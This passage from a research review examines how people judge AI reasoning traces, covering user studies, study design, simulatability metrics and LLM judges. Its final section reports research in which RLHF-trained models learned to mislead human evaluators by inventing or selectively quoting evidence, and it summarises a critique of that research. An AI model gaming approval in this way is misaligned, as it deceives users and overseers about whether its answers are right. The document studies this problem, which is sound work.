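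Both performance results point towards the structured steps being worse. For judging solutions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 percentage points worse to 5 points better, so a large improvement is unlikely but a substantial harm is still possible.

The figures for correcting solutions leave out everyone who never recognised a mistake. Of the 37 people with structured steps, 13 recognised at least one of the two wrong solutions, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary traces. If people who recognised none are counted as correcting none, the averages fall to about 13% for structured steps and 33% for ordinary traces. With so few people, the difference could be partly due to chance, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that structured steps make mistakes easier to see.

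Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefits of the structure. That is plausible, but the experiment changed structure and length together, so it cannot separate their effects. The two prompts also produced different solutions, and the mistakes in one set may have been easier to spot. He excluded about a third of the original 122 participants for failing attention checks or copying text. If one format made people more likely to copy text, the remaining groups may not be comparable.

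### Comparing the four studies

The LSAT study and Schröppel's experiment both found that people can like a display more without making better judgments with it. Of the four studies, these two test that claim best because each measured ratings and performance in separate, randomly assigned groups. Lim and colleagues make a similar claim about preference, but a two-vote gap is too small to support it. Bhambri and colleagues found a different mismatch, between what helps people follow reasoning and what helps train a model.

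Seeing reasoning at all may matter more for trust than the format of that reasoning. Trust rose when Fernandes and colleagues showed people some reasoning instead of none, but it was almost the same for full traces and summaries. Schröppel compared two kinds of reasoning and likewise found no clear difference in trust. Ratings of reliance varied more in Lim and colleagues' study, from 3.32 for direct answers to 4.04 for plain steps, but those participants saw all six formats and may have rated them relative to one another, which someone using a single product can't do.

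The performance figures can't be compared directly because they measure different tasks. Participants in Lim and colleagues' study picked the right step 95% of the time, while people using Schröppel's format judged 62% of solutions correctly, but this difference doesn't show that plain steps are better. One task used planted errors in short solutions that participants had seen in other versions. The other used real mistakes by a model that gets about 95% of such problems right, and these may have been much harder to find. The LSAT scores reflect both the participants' own ability and the quality of the AI's help, which can't be separated because the study had no group without AI.

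The "plain steps" in Lim and colleagues' study were text that GPT-5 wrote in its answer, and its solutions averaged about four steps across the formats. Readers did not see its hidden thinking, so it would be misleading to conclude from the study that products should show raw traces. In the LSAT study, the people who read a reasoning model's full raw traces did worst. A short series of steps may well be easier to check than a raw trace or a summary of one, but none of these studies compared all three using the same model and the same mistakes.

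## Designing studies that link metrics to readers' judgments

A study that links a metric to readers' judgments has to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the answer. If low-scoring traces tend to have wrong answers, readers may distrust them only because of the answers. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the answer affected trust more than the reasoning did. Researchers can avoid this problem with a crossed design, which includes traces with every combination of high or low score and right or wrong answer.

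### Crossing scores with answers

As a small example, the four traces below for the jacket problem share the same wording: "25% of $80 is A, so the sale price is B. The coupon takes $10 off the sale price of C. The jacket costs D."

| Self-consistency score | Answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | $20 | $60 | $60 | $50 |
| Low | Right | $20 | $55 | $60 | $50 |
| High | Wrong | $30 | $50 | $50 | $40 |
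| Low | Wrong | $30 | $55 | $50 | $40 |

Only the numbers differ, so length and tone cannot explain any difference in how readers respond. Researchers can't match real traces this closely, but they can generate many and pick sets of four that are similar in length and tone.

The high-scoring trace with the wrong answer miscalculates 25% of $80 as $30, an error that self-consistency is unlikely to detect. Because the score can miss such errors, expert annotators should label errors separately. The study also needs sound traces with low scores, such as ones in which the model corrects an earlier mistake and the metric treats the correction as a contradiction.

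The choice of traces affects how well a metric appears to match readers' judgments. In *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, Wei (2019) recommends testing a metric on output from many kinds of system. BLEU, for example, matches human judgment poorly on rule-based translation systems, and its correlations with human judgment rose when researchers left those systems out. A study of reasoning traces should likewise use traces from several models, with both planted and natural errors.

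Readers should see exactly the text that the metric scored. The questions should also be hard enough that readers can't work out the answers themselves.

### Measuring each judgment separately

Participants could first answer each question alone, then see the model's trace and answer, and then give a final answer, with a bonus if it is correct. This would measure reliance, because accepting a wrong answer would lose them the bonus. They could then rate their trust in the model.

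The people who report errors should be a separate group from those who give the reliance and trust judgments. Asking people whether a trace contains an error prompts them to look for one, and after the first trace they would expect the question every time. If the same people did both tasks, they would be reading like annotators when they made their reliance and trust judgments.

Wei advises asking people only one question about quality, because several sets of results can be confusing. That makes sense for ranking translation systems, but a single rating here would combine judgments the study needs to measure separately. The table shows which comparison to use for each question.

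| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Do low scores pick out errors that readers notice? | Error reports on flawed traces with low and high scores |
| Do low scores pick out sound reasoning that readers wrongly reject? | False alarms on sound traces with low and high scores |
| Do readers trust high-scoring reasoning more? | Trust at high and low scores, separately for right and wrong answers |
| Do readers judge answers better when the score is high? | Acceptance of right answers minus acceptance of wrong ones, at each score level |
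| Does reading the trace help at all? | Accuracy with the trace and with the model's answer alone |

Studies of reliance need to compare how often readers accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones, because higher overall acceptance can look like success even when readers are worse at telling the two apart. Suppose readers accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones when the score is high, but 70% and 30% when it is low. If half the answers at each score level are right, readers accept 70% of answers with high scores and 50% of those with low scores. But the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers is only 20 percentage points for high scores, compared with 40 for low ones.

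Researchers also have to decide whether to predict judgments of single traces or of whole models. Wei reports that BLEU's correlation with human ratings of translations into English was above 0.9 for whole systems, whose scores are averages over many sentences, but below 0.5 for individual sentences. A metric that works only on averages can help a developer choose between two models, but not a shopper who has only one trace.

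### How many judgments the study needs

Suppose readers report errors in 40% of flawed traces with high scores, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 55% for flawed traces with low scores. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists and 80% power, which is the chance of finding the difference if it does exist. The number of judgments in each group is:

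**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.55. The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% significance level and 80% power. This gives 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170.

The formula assumes independent judgments, but ten judgments from one person are not independent, because some people are more observant or suspicious than others. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence as the share of the variance in judgments that comes from stable differences between people. It ranges from 0, where one person's ten judgments are as informative as judgments from ten people, to 1, where each person gives the same response every time and ten judgments are no more informative than one.

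If each person gives m judgments and the intraclass correlation is ρ, the researchers have to multiply the sample by the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

With ten judgments per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the study needs about 323 judgments per group, or 33 people. Asking each person for more judgments helps less and less. With 40 judgments each, the study would still need 21 people per group, and it would need at least 17 however many traces each person read. The 0.1 is an assumption that a pilot study should check.

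Judgments of the same trace are not independent either, because some errors are easier to spot than others. Suppose the intraclass correlation for traces is also 0.1. If the 323 judgments covered only ten traces, they would be equivalent to about 64 independent judgments, far short of 170. Spread over 100 traces, they would be equivalent to about 152. This is why studies with few planted errors, such as Lim and colleagues' study with six per format, give such uncertain results.

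Some of the questions in the table need still more data. For example, testing whether the score's effect differs between right and wrong answers takes about four times as many judgments as testing a simple difference of the same size.

To predict the average rating of each trace, researchers also need to know how many people should rate it. Wei describes a method from translation research in which researchers collect about 100 ratings for each of a few items, then check how closely the average of the first 10 correlates with the average of the other 90. They increase the number from 10 until the correlation is high enough, and use that number for the remaining items. These initial ratings would also show how reliable the ratings are, which limits how well any metric can match them.

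### Experts and lay readers

Readers' expertise can change the result. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, asked nine AI experts and 11 laypeople to rate explanations of a program's decisions about loans and diabetes risk. Some explanations came from fixed templates, and others from a language model told to use only the information supplied. The table shows the average ratings for factual correctness on a five-point scale.

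| | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All explanations | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Explanations of which inputs mattered most | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts rated the language model's explanations as less factual than the template-based ones, while laypeople rated them as slightly more factual. Both groups found the language model's text more coherent, plausible and useful. A developer who tested a factuality metric only against lay ratings could therefore favor the text that experts rated as less factual.

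However, the evidence for opposite views is weak. The laypeople's difference was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.42). Agreement between raters on factual correctness was close to zero in both groups, even though the researchers calculated it from the three raters in each group who agreed most. The significance tests also treated around 14 ratings from each expert as independent.

The second row of the table suggests that laypeople did not judge the texts by fluency alone. The language model sometimes misread the chart showing which inputs mattered, and laypeople also rated it lower there on average than the template, although this difference was not significant either (p = 0.09). Feustel and colleagues think the templates' references to the chart helped laypeople check the facts.

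In a study of reasoning traces, experts should decide which traces contain errors, ideally without a time limit. The participants whose trust and reliance the study measures should resemble the product's users. For example, a study of a medical product for doctors should recruit doctors, and its results may not apply to patients.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Counterfactual simulatability tests whether an explanation helps someone predict how the model would answer a different question. After reading the complete jacket trace, a shopper would expect the model to answer $40 if the coupon were worth $20. If it answers $45, the trace gave her the wrong idea of how the model works.

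Researchers can check each reader's prediction by asking the model, so the measure does not depend on readers' opinions of the trace. It is also closer to faithfulness than a trust rating is. But it does not show whether the original answer is right, because a model that always leaves out the coupon could be perfectly predictable.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) developed the measure for free-text explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. In one of their examples, GPT-4 says it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it says the opposite. The explanation is coherent, but it misleads the reader about how the model will answer a related question.

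For each explanation, a language model writes several changed questions. Annotators then infer the model's answer to each one, or say that the explanation does not settle it. The main score is:

**precision = predictions that match the model's answer / questions that the explanation settles**

If a trace implies answers to eight of ten questions and the model gives six of those answers, the trace's precision is 75%. A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the questions to which the trace implies answers. It is higher when the trace applies to a wider range of cases.

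On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Overall, reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than an explanation written afterwards. As a check, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012 by one method and 0.021 by another). Noise is unlikely to explain this, because two annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. Even if the precision scores had a reliability of only 0.1, the highest expected correlation would be about 0.19. This is some of the most direct evidence that an explanation can seem plausible to people without helping them predict the model.

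The precision scores lack a baseline, though. People might have predicted many of the answers without an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a protocol that deals with this. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and makes a prediction. It then gets the explanation as well and predicts again. The value of the explanation is the improvement:

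**gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it**

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people, but a gain of two percentage points is weak support. With about 700 predictions with explanations and 700 without, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 points worse to 7 points better if all the predictions were independent. The gain also depended on how the researchers changed the question. Accuracy rose by 6 points when they added background facts, but stayed the same or fell slightly for two of the three sets of questions that language models wrote.

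Participants' comments help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but they could also mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. The participant had predicted the model's answer correctly before reading the explanation but got it wrong afterwards.

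Open-ended answers are harder to test because nobody can predict a model's exact words. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) suggests an explanation can still narrow the range of likely answers. If a model's explanation is that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that its summary of an article about the 2024 Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony.

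### Training a metric on human ratings

Researchers can bring a metric's scores closer to readers' judgments by training it to predict their ratings. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, did this for explanations of image classifiers. The explanations were heat maps of the important parts of an image, or lists of the concepts behind a classification. Twenty-four people rated about 21,000 image-explanation pairs, with five ratings per question for each pair. The researchers then trained a metric, the PASTA-score, to predict the most common rating.

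| Rating | Metric's correlation with the most common rating | One annotator's correlation with it |
|---|---|---|
| It matches how I would explain the classification | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| It can be trusted | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| It is easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.72 |

The annotators' figures may be too high, because the most common rating seems to include the annotator's own. The metric's test was demanding, because neither the images nor the explanation methods had appeared in training. The metric's figures are high enough to help compare methods over many images, but too low to predict how people would rate a particular explanation.

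The researchers then used the metric to improve explanations, training it on the question about how people would explain the classification themselves. This is a measure of plausibility. When they picked the best-scoring explanation for each image from 13 existing methods, average faithfulness stayed about the same (0.063, compared with 0.058 for the average method). They also built new heat maps by choosing a balance, λ, between the metric and the classifier's own scores:

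**weight = λ × PASTA-score + (1 − λ) × classifier's score**

In one of two examples from Kazmierczak and colleagues, using only the PASTA-score (λ = 1) raised that score from 4.13 to 4.32 but cut faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. The heat map highlighted irrelevant areas and missed others. In the other example, faithfulness barely changed. The first example shows that this damage can happen, but two images are too few to tell how often it does. Kazmierczak and colleagues also warn against ignoring the model's behaviour.

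Choosing among explanations that already have some basis in the model looks safer than generating new ones to please readers. A metric trained on trust ratings of reasoning traces could also learn to predict whether readers agree with the answer, regardless of the reasoning. Researchers could reduce this risk by training the metric on pairs of traces with the same answer.

### Showing suspected errors to readers

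*When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, a tool that tries to improve readers' judgments, rather than predict them, by pointing out suspicious steps. It splits a trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim and uses a language model to identify the premises of each. It checks facts against web search results. To check logic, it translates the premises and conclusion into formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that tests whether the conclusion follows. The interface marks suspected errors in red and draws arcs to the later steps that depend on them.

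The logic check treats even a small unstated assumption as an error, so it might flag the omission trace, where $50 doesn't follow from $60, but it will also flag many harmless gaps. On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors that annotators had labelled, but only 31% of its flags were correct. When asked only whether each sentence was wrong, GPT-5 found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct.

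The researchers argue that missed errors are worse than false flags because readers can check what the tool flags. This is reasonable if readers do check. But readers who trust the tool could reject a lot of sound reasoning, and others might start ignoring the flags after several false ones.

The user study does not show which happens. Sixteen people used ReasonDiag to examine two traces and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. But no one worked without the tool, both traces contained errors, and the study collected ratings and comments rather than counting how often participants were right. It therefore doesn't measure false alarms and can't support the paper's claim that the tool works better than reading plain text.

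A better test would show one group traces without flags and another group the same traces with ReasonDiag's flags. Some of the traces would be sound. A third group could see the traces with the same number of flags placed on random sentences. If random flags helped as much as ReasonDiag's, the benefit would come from making people read more carefully, not from the tool's ability to find errors.

### Language models as substitute readers

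Human judgments are expensive, so researchers often use language models in place of readers. Chen and colleagues found good support for this in their own task, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the yes/no questions, GPT-4 agreed with annotators about as well as they agreed with one another (0.49 and 0.50). On a second task, predicting which of two responses a model would prefer, GPT-4 agreed with annotators slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.30 and 0.27), but both figures are low.

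Hong and Roth's results are much less encouraging. Their language-model judge made the same yes/no prediction as people only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The tasks may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' annotators had passed a qualification test and followed strict rules about what an explanation implies. Hong and Roth's participants guessed what the model would say, sometimes by assuming it would repeat its first answer. A language model may be a good substitute for annotators who apply rules but not for ordinary readers.

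Explanations also improved the models' predictions far more than people's. Average accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for the stronger of Hong and Roth's two model judges, about 31 for the weaker one, and two for people. These figures are not directly comparable, because the judges' averages cover explanations from three models, while people saw only GPT-4's. The judges could also decline to guess, which probably counted as a wrong prediction, so some of their gain may have come from guessing more often once they had an explanation.

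The choice of substitute for human readers can reverse the result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two models that researchers had trained to explain their own behaviour. Five other language models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, tried to predict what the trained models would do. The explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often false. Without a human comparison, we can't know which of the five is most like a reader.

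Language models are useful in pilot studies, for example to find questions that are neither trivial nor impossible. Before using models in place of readers in the main study, researchers should check that the models reproduce the effect being studied. A model that agrees with people on most traces could still give the wrong result if it detected contradictions in low-scoring traces much more often than people do.

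### Optimizing for approval

The main objection to bringing metrics closer to readers' judgments is that developers will optimize models for approval. A model can gain approval by making wrong answers more convincing as well as by giving right ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide whether each answer about a passage was right, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

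People approved of more of the models' answers after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. The table shows results on the passages for two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. It also shows results on the programs for a simple reward. The rate of wrongly accepted answers is the share of wrong answers that people judged correct.

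| | Change in approval (percentage points) | Change in wrongly accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | +18.3 points |

The trained model invented or selectively quoted evidence, and sometimes gave arguments that were consistent but untrue. A coherence metric would not detect such arguments, and might even give them high scores.

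Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to this experiment in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* They found that the reward models for the passage questions had no access to the passages, so these models could reward persuasive arguments but had no good way to reward true ones. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It is not surprising that the model learned to be persuasive, since it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

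Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but this time they provided the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the full passages.

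This weakens Wen and colleagues' claim that ordinary RLHF has such a large effect, but it does not refute the objection to optimizing for approval. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and did not rerun the human study, so they did not test whether people would still accept more wrong answers from the retrained model. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products whose developers optimized for users' feedback. A company that trained its models on readers' trust ratings would be doing something similar.

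Together, the two papers suggest that approval is most dangerous as a target when the people or reward models giving it can't check the answer. Developers who train on readers' judgments should therefore collect them from people with enough time and information to tell right answers from wrong ones. After training, they should repeat the crossed study with new readers and measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. If readers accept more of both, the model may only have become more persuasive.
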